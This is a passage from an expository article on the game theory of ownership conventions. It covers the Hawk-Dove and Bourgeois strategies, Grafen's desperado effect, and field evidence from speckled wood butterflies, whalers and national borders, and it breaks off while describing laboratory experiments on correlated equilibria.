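They modelled the second problem with animals of two sizes, in which each animal misjudges its opponent's relative size one time in three. The larger animal always wins a fight. The rule "escalate if the opponent seems smaller and retreat if it seems larger" was stable when the cost of losing was between about 0.2 and 18 times the value of the prize. When opponents seem equal, animals may have to randomize again. With C = 1.5V, as in the running example, they escalate 47% of the time. Selten's result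 doesn't rule this out, because two animals that each judge the other to be equal are in the same role.

In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues modelled intruders that sometimes mistake themselves for owners. They found that this confusion can widen the conditions under which the Bourgeois strategy is stable.

The running example shows one way confusion favours Bourgeois. Suppose real owners always know they are owners, but 30% of intruders also think they are. Of every 13 animals that think they are owners, 10 are right. With V = 4 and C = 6, an animal does better to yield only if its rival has at least a 2/3 chance of holding firm.

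In an anti-Bourgeois population, an animal that thinks it is the owner is supposed to yield. If it really is the owner, its rival holds firm 70% of the time, since the other 30% of intruders mistakenly think they are owners and yield. If it is a mistaken intruder, its rival is the real owner and always yields. Overall, its rival holds firm in only 7 of 13 cases, or 54%. Holding firm now does better than yielding, so anti-Bourgeois is unstable.

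In a Bourgeois population, the same animal is supposed to hold firm. Its rival also holds firm in 3 of the 10 cases where the animal is right and in all 3 where it is wrong. The rival therefore holds firm in 6 of 13 cases, or 46%, which is low enough to make holding firm worthwhile for the animal. In this example, anti-Bourgeois is stable only when fewer than 20% of intruders are confused, while Bourgeois is stable up to 50%.

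Confusion over ownership makes the anti-Bourgeois rule unstable, even though animals would do better under confusion if they all followed it. At 30% confusion, Bourgeois animals fight in 30% of their meetings and average a payoff of 1.1. If they all followed anti-Bourgeois, they would never fight, because the real owner would always yield, and they would average 2. But each would gain by breaking the rule.

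Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues also studied a more realistic contest, in which animals search for sites over many rounds and can lose a site or be injured. Only animals that end up with a site benefit, and injured ones benefit less. In earlier versions of this model, respect for ownership could evolve only if owners were more likely to win fights. Allowing mistakes removed that requirement in some cases. Even so, the researchers concluded that confusion doesn't fully explain why anti-Bourgeois is so rare in nature.

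### Learning to follow a random signal

Ownership is one of many signals a population could follow. In 2019 Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay proposed a theory of how people come to follow random signals from their surroundings. They treated a social norm as a pair of beliefs about what to do on seeing each signal and what the other person will do on seeing theirs. A norm is worth following only if what it tells a person to do is the best response to what it leads them to expect from the other. It is consistent if, when two people both follow it, each is also responding as well as possible to what the other actually does. Morsky and Akçay proved that an evolutionarily stable norm must be consistent. In their model, a player without a norm worth following plays the mixed equilibrium.

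Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, restates the theory for chicken. Consider a signal that never tells both players to hold firm. Let b be the probability that it tells both to yield, and let L be the temptation, which is the extra payoff from holding firm rather than yielding when the other player yields. Measure payoffs in units of what a player gets by yielding alone, with a crash worth 0. A player told to yield will do so only if

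b < 1/(1 + 2L).

In Aumann's version of chicken, yielding alone pays 2 and the temptation is 7 − 6 = 1, so L = 0.5 and the limit on b is 1/2. This matches the referee's best odds in that game. If L rises to 2 and the payoff for both yielding stays at 3 times the payoff for yielding alone, the limit falls to 1/5. Players who follow the signal then average 3 times the payoff for yielding alone, compared with 1.67 times for those who randomize separately. The whole gain comes from avoiding crashes, since the pair here gets the same total whether one yields or both do.

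Puelma Touzel then lets four norms compete: following the signal, doing the opposite, always holding firm, and randomizing independently. Players meet in random pairs, and norms with higher payoffs become more common. Always holding firm is never stable. Randomizing survives only very small disturbances, and a shift of about one part in a thousand was enough to dislodge it. When b is high, populations from almost any starting mix end up following the signal. When b is low, doing the opposite can also be stable, and a sizeable share of starting mixes lead to it.

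If players do the opposite of what a shared signal directs, they crash whenever it directs both to yield. In Aumann's game, this makes the opposite rule unstable if the signal directs both to yield more than one time in five. Ownership never assigns yielding to both players, so reversing the ownership rule causes no crashes. Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois are therefore equally stable, and a model of pure ownership can't predict which one will emerge.

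In an extension, Puelma Touzel has each pair take its signal from what another pair did in the previous round, so the signal doesn't need an outside source. Once everyone follows the signal, behaviour in each round provides the correlation needed in the next.

### Thumbs, telephones and the order of invention

Puelma Touzel assumes that the players have already settled on which signal to watch, and Herrmann and Skyrms ask how the players do so. They start with an example from David Lewis, whose home town of Oberlin, Ohio, once had a telephone system that cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people called back, they would get a busy signal, and if both waited, they would stay disconnected. By custom, the original caller called back. Lewis noted that the rule could as well have been that the person called would do it, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first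 in the alphabet.

In 2005, the biologist Ilan Eshel made the same point about contests. A rule that the person with the longer thumb wins would prevent fights just as well as respect for owners would. Eshel concluded that game theory alone can't explain the rules we observe, and that we also need to know a population's history.

Whichever rule becomes established first, ownership or thumb length, can keep the other out, although neither is better. Suppose thumb length is unrelated to ownership. A person who follows the thumb rule among people who respect ownership will sometimes hold firm against an owner and sometimes yield to an intruder. With V = 4 and C = 6, that person averages 1.25, while the others average 2 among themselves. If the thumb rule were already common, a person who respected ownership would average 1.25 and the others 2.

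Herrmann and Skyrms therefore want a model in which rules can be invented, not just chosen from the modeller's list. They combine two kinds of urn model. In the first, each ball represents an individual, and its colour represents that individual's strategy. Two balls are drawn to play the game, and each strategy gains new balls in proportion to its payoff. In the second, the urn also contains a special ball, and drawing it adds a ball of a new colour. In the combined model, successful rules spread while new ones keep appearing.

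Early draws have the largest effect in this kind of process, because four extra balls matter a great deal in an urn of ten but hardly at all in an urn of a thousand. Herrmann and Skyrms suggest that the order of invention can represent salience, or how readily people notice a difference. Ownership would then have an advantage over thumb length because somebody is likely to think of it first. This is plausible for people, but part of the explanation then comes from psychology rather than the game.

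### Choosing whom to meet

Most of these models pair individuals at random, but in dynamic network models, individuals learn whom to interact with as well as how to behave. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) reports that dynamic network models tend to produce anti-ownership norms, which makes the prevalence of ownership harder to explain as a convention.

One possible reason is that the intruder usually starts the meeting. An intruder gets 0 every time under Bourgeois, so it has little reason to come back, but it gets 4 under anti-Bourgeois. If individuals learn to repeat visits that were rewarded, anti-Bourgeois will spread.

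According to *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, ownership is a true convention when the stakes are low, but it then rarely evolves. When the stakes are high, ownership predominates, but it is no longer a convention because the opposite rule wouldn't have served as well. The article suggests that a rule could begin for non-conventional reasons and become a convention later. A population might respect owners at first because they had an advantage, and continue after the advantage had gone. That would fit the earlier example, in which a small advantage determined which rule started but either rule could persist.

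Partner choice can also protect a convention from individuals who are strong enough to ignore it. *Avoiding the bullies* models fights in which the higher-ranking player gets an extra payoff. When players meet at random, the convention survives considerable inequality but collapses if the extra payoff is large enough, and the population splits into Hawks and Doves. When players can choose their partners, the convention survives however unequal they are, because the others stop interacting with the aggressive ones.

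## When the losing side stops yielding

The case for Bourgeois assumes that every animal is the owner in about half of its contests, but many animals cannot expect that. If every territory in a wood already has an owner that will keep it for years, a bird without a territory could keep yielding until it died and never breed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that such a bird has no reason to respect owners.

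### How respect for owners can undermine itself

Maynard Smith and Parker treated V and C as fixed numbers, and Grafen asked what they consist of. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, so a payoff must be the number of offspring an animal can still expect. The cost of losing a fight is then the number it can expect after retreating minus the number it can expect after fighting and losing. Both numbers depend on what the rest of the population does.

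If every animal respects owners, whoever wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time, so V is high. An animal that retreats can breed only if it later finds an empty territory. When empty territories are rare, it has almost no chance of offspring after retreating, so it would lose almost nothing more by dying in a fight, and C is close to zero. Bourgeois is stable only when C is greater than V, but respect for owners raises V and lowers C. If there are no empty territories at all, C is zero, and animals that refuse to yield both as owners and as intruders will spread.

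In a population that ignores ownership, territories change hands often, so winning one is worth less, and a loser that survives might soon own one.

The argument holds only if territories last for some time, animals can't reproduce without one, and vacancies are rare. Probably none of this is true of speckled wood butterflies. They occupy patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, which can disappear within two hours while new ones form elsewhere, and some of their mating probably happens away from the patches. Grafen accepted that respect for owners could be stable in this species.

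If the loser of a fight always dies, an intruder should attack whenever its chance of winning is higher than its chance of finding a vacancy later. Suppose that a territory is worth 4 offspring over a lifetime. An intruder as strong as the owner can expect 2 offspring from fighting. By retreating, it can expect 4 times its chance of finding a vacancy, so it should retreat only if that chance is above one half. An intruder that would win just one fight in ten should still attack if its chance of finding a vacancy is below one in ten, and the owner can't drive it off just by showing its greater strength. This is why Grafen thought that the argument also applies when owners really are stronger.

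### Size and age

Ownership is an example of what Grafen called a divisive asymmetry, a difference that, if respected, leaves some individuals always on the losing side from some point in their lives onward. He called the resulting breakdown of the convention the desperado effect.

Adult size is divisive if only the winners of fights reproduce, because the smallest adult will never be larger than its rivals. Under a rule that the larger animal wins, it has nothing to lose by fighting. A rule that the older animal wins avoids this problem because a young animal yields now and wins later, and fighting would risk the offspring it can expect in old age. A rule that the younger animal wins fails because an old animal will be on the losing side for the rest of its life.

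Owners often seem to win without a fight, which is puzzling if desperados are common. Grafen argued that most intruders aren't trying to take the territory yet. An animal looking for a vacancy has to provoke owners into showing themselves and then leave. An animal that has decided to fight may first test several owners to find the weakest. An observer would record many quick retreats and perhaps one serious fight, though they are all part of a single plan to fight for a territory.

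The objection does not rule out the Bourgeois strategy when the stakes are small. Maynard Smith had cited male lions, which leave a female in heat to whichever male is already with her. Access to females matters greatly to a male lion over his lifetime, but each dispute decides access to only one female, so a male that gives way still has many other chances to mate.

### A fresh coin and a fixed role

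The difference between size and age also applies to signals. The following example doesn't come from Grafen. In each period, an animal meets a rival over a prize worth V. If they fight, one of them dies, and each is equally likely to die. The survivor takes the prize and meets a new rival in the next period. A payoff one period away is worth d times the same payoff today, where d is below 1 and could represent the chance of living that long.

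Suppose that a fresh coin settles each meeting. An animal wins half the tosses, so its average prize is V/2 per period, and its future from the next period onward is worth

F = d × (V/2) / (1 − d).

An animal that loses the toss gets F by yielding. If it fights, it dies half the time and otherwise gets V + F. Yielding is at least as good when F ≥ (V + F)/2, or F ≥ V. This is the familiar condition that losing a fight must do at least as much harm as the prize is worth, except that the loser now forfeits its whole future. Substituting for F gives d ≥ 2/3. When d is 0.9, yielding is worth 4.5V and fighting 2.75V, but when d falls to 0.5, yielding is worth 0.5V and fighting 0.75V.

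If a fixed difference always favours the same side, the other side gets 0 by yielding today and in every later period, while a single fight is worth V/2 on average. Fighting is better at any value of d, because even a patient animal gains nothing later by yielding now.

The favoured side has much more to lose. If d is 0.9 and its later rivals will all yield, its future is worth 9V. Against a rival that is sure to fight, it gets 9V by giving up one prize and only 5V by fighting. The losing side's threat to fight is therefore believable, at least if the favoured side's advantage comes from a label it can't lose. An owner, by contrast, loses its advantage when it gives up its territory.

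The coin prevents fights only if the survivor of a fight would go on to meet new rivals. If the two animals were each other's only rivals, the survivor would take every later prize unopposed. Fighting would then give a half chance of all the prizes from today onward, while yielding would give, on average, half the prizes from tomorrow onward. Fighting is better at every d, so the loser of even a fair coin toss would fight.

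Yielding is worthwhile as long as future contests are worth at least V to the loser. This can hold even if the coin is biased against the loser. When d is 0.9, the loser will still yield if it wins only one toss in nine, and when d is 0.99, about one in a hundred. If the two sides take strict turns, d can be as low as 0.62, because today's loser is certain to win next time.

The time between tosses also affects whether the losing side yields, and a fair draw that is never repeated fixes the roles permanently. When d is 0.9, the side that lost the toss does better to yield if the roles last for up to 15 periods before the next toss, but at 16 it does better to fight at the start. If winning a fight also brought the favoured role until the next toss, the limit would be only 3 periods.

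### Fights to the death

Biologists have found a similar threshold in studying why some animals kill their rivals. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar modelled fights that end when one side gives up or dies. One important factor was how the value of the prize compared with the value of the animal's future.

*Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* extends this condition to related rivals. Fatal fighting can arise when the value of the future divided by the value of the current prize is less than 1 − r, where r is the rivals' relatedness, from 0 for strangers to 1/2 for full siblings in most species. Strangers may fight to the death when the future is worth less than the prize, as in the coin example, but for full siblings the future has to be worth less than half the prize.

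At most one of several newly emerged honeybee queens can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death although they are probably relatives, according to the review *Game theory in biology*. The review also describes male fig wasps, which fight dangerously over the females that emerge in the same fig. Males injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge per fig.

Male fig wasps that lose contests rarely reproduce, and males don't give up even against stronger rivals. Male damselflies that lose contests for mating sites have other options. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* discusses both cases and calls such evidence indirect, because biologists lack good comparisons of how many offspring winners and losers have over a lifetime. The cases support the claim that animals fight harder when they have little chance of reproducing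 later, but they don't show a population abandoning a convention it once followed.

### Payoffs that depend on the whole population

An owner that loses its territory becomes a desperado itself, so desperation should make owners fight harder too. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) pointed out in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that Grafen's argument therefore doesn't explain why owners and intruders would behave differently. In their model, V and C follow from how the population lives instead of being assumed.

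In the model, each owner produces young at a steady rate, and the young start out as floaters, animals without a territory. When an owner dies of causes other than fighting, a floater takes its place. Floaters also inspect occupied territories, and if both the floater and the owner are willing to fight, each is equally likely to win. The loser dies with a fixed probability. The amount of fighting affects how many floaters there are and how long they wait for a territory.

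If floaters never challenge owners, each owner's death makes room for one floater, so a newborn's chance of ever holding a territory is the owners' death rate divided by the birth rate. A floater does better to wait only when this chance is above one half if losing a fight is always fatal, as in the earlier calculation, or above two thirds if losing is fatal half the time. Complete respect is therefore stable only if owners leave fewer than two young each on average. This condition is demanding, and to that extent the model supports Grafen.

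But it also allows a middle course that he didn't consider. As floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, leaving less competition for the next vacancy and making waiting more attractive. The population can then settle at a point where floaters challenge owners only some of the time. Territories are also worth more when there are fewer floaters, which gives owners more reason to defend theirs. Kokko and colleagues call the result partial respect.

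In one modelled case, owners and floaters both have a death rate from causes other than fighting that is half the birth rate, and a floater inspects ten territories in the time an owner takes to produce one offspring. If losing a fight is fatal half the time, floaters challenge owners in one encounter in ten. If it is fatal one time in ten, they challenge every time. Partial respect for ownership would also explain why floaters approach owners at all, which makes little sense if they always retreat.

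Kokko and colleagues then drew 1,000 random sets of death rates, fighting risks and inspection rates, and started each population with everyone always fighting. In 592 cases the population moved to full or partial respect for owners. In 398 it kept fighting, and in only 10 did it reach anti-Bourgeois. In those 10, the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters.

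The 398 populations are the ones Grafen had in mind. Floaters tend to keep fighting when their own lives are short, owners live long, and territories are hard to find. The researchers drew the values evenly from a range instead of taking them from real species, so the proportions don't estimate how often each outcome occurs in nature. But they show that respect for owners can be much easier to reach than anti-Bourgeois, even when owners have no advantage in a fight. In the model, anti-Bourgeois is also stable whenever full or partial respect is.

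Differences in strength had a fairly small effect. In one comparison, strong animals always beat weak ones, and they came to make up 94% of owners and 48% of floaters. Floaters then challenged owners in about 23% of encounters, compared with 40% when strength made no difference.

### Labels that never change sides

People rarely change race or caste, and most do not change gender. By Grafen's definition, a rule that always favours one race or caste rests on a divisive asymmetry. Yet such rules can last for generations.

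*Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) reviews models of how such conventions arise. In these models, people from two labelled groups meet at random and can treat a partner differently depending on the partner's label. Over time, they copy whatever works for others in their own group. In the hawk-dove game, the two groups can settle into a pattern in which one always holds firm and the other always yields. Without labels, a population can't reach this pattern, because nobody knows which role to take.

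Labels also produce inequality even when an equal split is possible. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, modelled pairs who first divide the work needed to produce something and then divide the product. The population had two groups, identical apart from their labels. From 100 million random starting points, only 20% of populations reached equal work for equal reward, compared with 60% without labels. Letting people adjust their demands to how much work their partner had done helped somewhat, but 56% of populations still ended up with one group getting less than its work deserved. Anyone who deviated alone from one of these arrangements did worse.

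The model doesn't determine which group loses, since the groups are identical. One proposal is that the outcome depends on group size. Members of a minority meet the majority more often than the reverse, so they learn how to deal with it sooner. If fights are very damaging, they first learn to yield, and the majority then learns to hold firm. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022), Amadae and Watts found that this difference in learning speed favours majorities when conflict is damaging and minorities when it isn't. Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, doubts that similar models of bargaining reveal much about real discrimination. He argues that neither their resemblance to society nor the available data strongly supports them, and that they do little even to show how discrimination could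 arise.

Whichever group loses, its members keep yielding because each contest is small and a fight would be no less harmful after many losses. Even if the convention always favors the other side, each member does better to yield at every meeting, however large the group's combined losses become.

They also have a life outside these contests. Suppose the animal in the repeated example also gets a livelihood worth b in every period it survives. Even if it never wins a prize, its future is now worth db/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, that is 9b, so it does better to yield whenever b is at least a ninth of the prize. Someone who always steps aside on a narrow path loses a few seconds each time, but a dangerous fight would put everything else in their life at risk. The desperado effect depends on the contest deciding most of what a person has to live for.

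The convention also depends on people being unable to change their label. In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues studied groups whose members could adopt the other group's markers. Those who were doing badly switched, and the unfair arrangement could not survive. Unfairness was also less likely to evolve when people couldn't always tell who belonged to which group. Members of a more powerful group gain by adopting markers that set them apart.

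If people can't switch labels, a large part of the losing group has to act together to overturn the convention. In the hawk-dove example, members of the favoured group do better to hold firm until more than two-thirds of the losing group hold firm too. Until then, anyone in the losing group who resists does worse than if they had yielded. O'Connor concludes that moral education and anti-bias training may achieve little on their own, because they leave each person's best choice unchanged. She thinks giving people on the losing side places to meet and coordinate may help more.

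The losing side is less likely to resist if it still gets a small share. In O'Connor's bargaining models, the losing group gets a share such as 3 out of 10, but gets nothing if it demands more and the bargain fails. Poverty makes getting nothing harder to bear, so a poorer group tends to accept less, and its losses can weaken its position in later bargains. Grafen's intruders, however, get nothing by yielding, so poverty makes fighting more attractive to them.

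## Field evidence: animals, whalers and borders

The best-known field test of the Bourgeois rule came about by accident, as Nick Davies hadn't read Maynard Smith and Parker when he began it. In 1976 Davies, a zoologist who had just finished his doctorate at Oxford, wanted to know whether a territory becomes harder to win back the longer a newcomer has held it. He first tried pied wagtails but couldn't catch them, so he turned to the speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, where he was living. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar 2018) contains an interview in which Davies looks back on the study and on what he now thinks he got wrong.

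### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

Male speckled woods perch in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and watch for females. When a second male flies in, the two spiral around each other and one leaves. Davies marked several hundred butterflies to tell them apart and found that the intruder always left. The spirals lasted less than five seconds, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013).

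He first checked that intruders wanted the sunspots. Whenever he removed an owner, the next male to come down from the canopy settled in the sunspot and began to defend it. Sunspots seem to be worth having. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let virgin females choose between two males in a large enclosure with one sunspot. The male that held the sunspot got about twice as many matings.

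In the main experiment, Davies kept an owner in a net until a newcomer had settled on his patch, then released the owner. The newcomer won every time, even when he had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the patch for hours. Davies had expected the opposite. If owners won because they were better fighters, the original owner should have taken his patch back. To check whether captivity had weakened the owners, Davies released some of them onto empty patches, and they quickly settled again.

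Davies also tried to make two males owners of the same patch by slipping a second one in unnoticed. The first male usually saw the other and chased it off, and Davies remembers succeeding only about five times. When the two males did meet, they fought much harder than usual. The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted by Econlib (2013), says that these contests lasted ten times as long on average. The Bourgeois model predicts longer, harder fights when both sides think they are the owner. Davies was so pleased with the fights that he forgot to record who won.

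Maynard Smith liked to tell a similar story, recorded by Web of Stories, about butterflies whose males wait for females on hilltops. A researcher gave one male a hilltop on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and gave another male the same hilltop on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. On Sunday he released both, and they had a long fight. The story is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researcher, L. E. Gilbert, never finished or published the work. He told Yee (2003) that a virus had killed his caterpillars.

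### Later tests of the butterfly result

Wickman and Wiklund (1983) repeated the situation in Davies's experiment and got the opposite result. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, they recorded 17 cases in which an owner left his sunspot, returned to find another male there and regained it. The fights they filmed were also longer than those Davies saw, averaging 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days.

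The net may explain the difference. Stutt and Willmer suggested in 1998 that the warmer male wins. A male sitting in the sun warms up, while one held in a net may have cooled down. Davies's check doesn't rule this out, since a cold butterfly could reoccupy an empty patch without beating anyone. Davies himself doubted the idea because males in the canopy were in the sun too.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, studied two populations of speckled wood butterflies to test whether residents win contests because they are warmer or because the butterflies treat residency as an arbitrary cue. They rejected both explanations and concluded that more aggressive males win sunspots in the first place, then keep winning because each win makes the next more likely. In their view, arbitrary settlement may be rare or absent in the wild.

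Their explanation fits the returning owners in the 1983 study, but it doesn't fit Davies's reversals. A male who held a patch because he was more aggressive should have beaten a newcomer that had been there for two minutes. So either the net affected Davies's owners, or the Wytham butterflies followed a different rule that summer.

Davies now favours a simpler account, that a sunspot wasn't worth a serious fight when another would soon be free. That summer was exceptionally sunny, with plenty of sunspots, and most of the males waiting in the canopy eventually got one, "almost like seats on a bus". Where sunspots are scarcer, contests last longer. This agrees with Grafen, who had named the species as one in which respect for owners could be stable. But plentiful sunspots only explain why one of the two males would leave quickly. Some rule about who leaves still seems necessary to explain why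 the earlier owner was always the one to leave. Davies hoped that somebody would go back to Wytham in a summer with fewer sunspots, but as far as he knew in 2016, nobody had.

Motivation also affects who wins. Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund released pairs of males in large outdoor cages with one good sunspot and waited until one male was clearly dominant. According to BugBlog (2011), half of the losing males that then encountered females won their next contest. A male that has met females near a patch has reason to value it more, so he persists longer. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that among males that had never fought before, the more active ones tended to win, while age and body form made little difference.

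More radically, Takeuchi (2016) proposes in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* that the spirals aren't contests. He points out that butterflies have no weapons and that nobody has shown how a spiralling male could harm a rival that refused to display. He argues that males can't reliably tell the sex of a flying butterfly, so each chases the other in case it is a female, and the first to give up leaves. A male that has been in a patch for a long time will chase for longer because he has found it to be safe. *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* supports the idea that butterflies don't know what they are chasing. If Takeuchi is right, the butterflies aren't playing the hawk-dove game, because neither male risks a fight by staying.

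### Owners that fight harder

Owners win in many other species, and Kokko and colleagues list examples from sea urchins to mammals. In most of these species, though, ownership seems to change the animal or the value of what it owns.

According to *The Decision to Fight or Flee*, a submissive cricket that occupies an artificial shelter becomes aggressive and often beats an aggressive intruder. The effect appears after about two minutes, peaks at about 15, and fades within about 15 minutes of losing the shelter. Occupying the shelter makes the cricket more willing to fight without changing its size or strength.

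John Krebs ran the experiment on great tits that Davies had wanted to run on wagtails, and found that the longer a newcomer had held a territory, the harder it was for the original owner to remove it. Male red-winged blackbirds that spent a week in captivity won their territories back from replacements that had been there for two or three days, but not from those that had been there for six or seven.

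The effect of time in residence helps to distinguish a convention from a real advantage. If the rule is simply that the owner wins, a minute of ownership should count as much as a week, as it did for Davies's butterflies. If newcomers become harder to remove with time, they probably have more to fight for because they are learning where the food is or putting work into the place.

Even so, a real advantage doesn't rule out a role for convention. Kokko and colleagues note that the effect of residence is often strongest between rivals of about the same size, when strength can't decide the contest. They also complain that most researchers record who won, while the theory is about who was willing to fight. One study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight, which are the most important cases for measuring respect for ownership.

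Counting every retreat would be the opposite error, because many intruders may only be checking for a vacancy. Grafen suspected that an intruding butterfly would never approach a sunspot if it could see from further away that the spot was taken. He also distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners. Intruders may retreat every day from owners who hold their territories only because they won them in real fights. In Kokko and colleagues' models, too, strong animals can accumulate as owners and then usually win, even against intruders that have no respect for ownership.

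In *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) varied the size of rival tawny dragons, a territorial Australian lizard, and which of them was resident. They recorded which lizard attacked first as well as which one won. Residency was the best predictor of which lizard attacked first, while size, residency and attacking first all affected which one won. So residents and intruders behaved differently before either was hurt, but ownership alone didn't settle the result.

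An even better method is to swap the roles of the same two animals. Hans Kummer and colleagues did this with hamadryas baboons in the early 1970s. They let one male spend a short time with a female while another male watched. When the second male was then put in the enclosure, he didn't try to take her. The researchers reversed the roles with a different female, and the former owner held back, so a difference in strength can't explain both results. This is probably the best evidence for Bourgeois behaviour. But Bachmann and Kummer later found that a rival also takes into account how much the female prefers her partner, which affects how much he would gain by taking her.

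### Animals that give way to intruders

Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which residents systematically give way, as the anti-Bourgeois rule requires. The more famous is *Oecobius civitas*, a small spider that lives in groups on the undersides of rocks. J. W. Burgess described it in *Scientific American* in 1976. When a spider that has fled its hiding place enters another spider's, the resident runs out without attacking and looks for a new place. This can set off a chain in which most of the group changes places.

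This chain of moves is the endless turnover that was supposed to make such a rule impossible. It may be tolerable here because moving takes a few seconds and the spiders move only when disturbed. But the evidence is a description in a general article about social spiders, and Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams have since questioned it. A resident might also bolt because the intruder could as easily be a predator as another spider. A better test would be to introduce a single spider gently and see whether the resident still leaves when it has few other places to go.

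The other species is the goldeye, a North American fish, which was observed in captivity. A fish in a tank can't leave the area, so it may not behave as it would in a river.

In their 2015 review, *The evolution of respect for property*, Sherratt and Mesterton-Gibbons concluded that respect for owners is widespread among animals but often incomplete, and that owners rarely defer to intruders. *Game theory in biology* attributes most victories by owners to greater fighting ability or stronger motivation. Davies agrees, and says he was too quick to accept that an arbitrary convention explained his own results. The field evidence therefore gives good support to the claim that ownership affects who fights, but weak support to the claim that any other visible difference would have worked as well.

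### Whalers

People have also had to settle disputes over ownership far from any court. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a whaling crew might kill a whale that had escaped from another ship with a harpoon in it. Both crews had a claim to the whale, and a fight would have taken time away from hunting and perhaps killed some of the men.

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson examined how British and American whalers dealt with this in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989). He found different customs for different whales:

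- For right whales, which are slow, a whale belonged to a crew only while a line attached it to their boat. If the line broke, anyone could take the whale. Whalers called this rule "fast-fish, loose-fish".
- Sperm whales are faster and more dangerous, and crews often threw harpoons attached to a floating block of wood instead of the boat. The first crew to get a harpoon into the whale kept its claim for as long as it continued the chase.
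- Off Cape Cod, crews killed finback whales with explosive lances. The whales sank and washed ashore days later. The crew that had killed the whale owned it, and whoever found it on the beach got a small reward.

Each rule depended on something that both crews could usually see, and a captain who was second to one whale could expect to be first to another. No ship always lost, so no captain became a desperado in Grafen's sense.

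But Ellickson didn't think the rules were arbitrary. He argued that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that maximize their members' combined wealth, and that each whaling custom suited the way crews hunted a particular kind of whale. If any ship could have taken a sperm whale whenever no line held it, crews would have had less reason to do the dangerous work of harpooning it first. A coin toss would have prevented fights between ships, but it would have rewarded crews that arrived late as much as the crew that harpooned the whale.

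A weakness of Ellickson's argument is that he knew the customs before he explained them, and somebody could probably have found reasons why a different set was efficient. The whalers also had ties to one another and could be held to account. Many of the American crews came from a few New England ports, where a captain's reputation mattered, and some disputes reached the courts, which tended to uphold the customs. The rules served only the whalers, settling who got each whale without limiting how many whales died.

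### Borders

States have no court that can reliably force them to give up land, and a war over a border often costs more than the land is worth. An old boundary can settle the matter because both sides can find it on a map. Spain's South American colonies generally adopted their colonial administrative boundaries as borders when they became independent. In 1964, the members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence, although colonial officials had drawn many of them with little regard for who lived there. Morocco and Somalia objected, and Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region in 1977 and lost.

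In *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011), the political scientists David Carter and Hein Goemans looked for this effect in borders that changed during the twentieth century. New borders that followed earlier administrative lines were less likely to lead to later disputes than those that didn't.

Old borders can also cause disputes. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016), Scott Abramson and David Carter compared European boundaries from before the French Revolution with states' territorial claims after the Napoleonic Wars. Claims were more common where earlier boundaries had run. They argue that a government that wants more land needs a claim with an obvious limit, and an old border provides one. When a region has had two borders, each neighbour has a line to defend, much as two butterflies each had a claim to the same patch of sunlight in Davies's experiment.

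Neither study can fully separate the effect of a boundary from the reasons for its location. Old boundaries often follow rivers and mountains, which are easier to defend, or separate people who speak different languages. They also tend to lie where two powers were evenly matched. A border that both sides respect may therefore only reflect how far each army could advance. Researchers can't swap the roles of two states, as Kummer did with two baboons.

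The relative strength of African states has changed a great deal since 1964, but few of their borders have moved, which is hard to explain by strength alone. Pressure from outside powers may be part of the reason. Even the secessions have mostly followed old lines. Eritrea became independent of Ethiopia in 1993 within its former colonial borders, and South Sudan separated from Sudan in 2011 roughly along the provincial boundary of 1956. But agreeing to keep an old border doesn't settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about where it runs. In 1998 Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war after a clash around Badme, a small town that each believed was on its own side of the colonial border, and tens of thousands of people died.

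## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can have students at computers trade places in a contest to see whether a convention still holds, which they can't do with neighbouring states. In a typical session, a dozen people play chicken or a similar game for points that convert into small sums of money, usually with a new anonymous partner each round. Before some rounds, the computer draws a pair of actions at random and shows each player only their own action as advice. The players know the probability of each pair and are free to ignore the advice. Experimenters then measure how often people follow it, and whether they earn more than they would in the mixed equilibrium, where each player randomizes separately.

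### Doubt about the other player

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, gave people private advice in a hawk-dove game. According to Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, a player who held firm against a yielding rival got 48 points, and the rival got 9. Each player got 39 if both yielded and 3 if both held firm. In three-quarters of rounds, the computer advised one player to hold firm and the other to yield, favouring each side equally often. In the rest, it advised both to yield. If both players always followed the advice, each would average 31.125 points. Duffy and Feltovich give the average in the mixed equilibrium as 20.4, though the payoffs they list make it 21.

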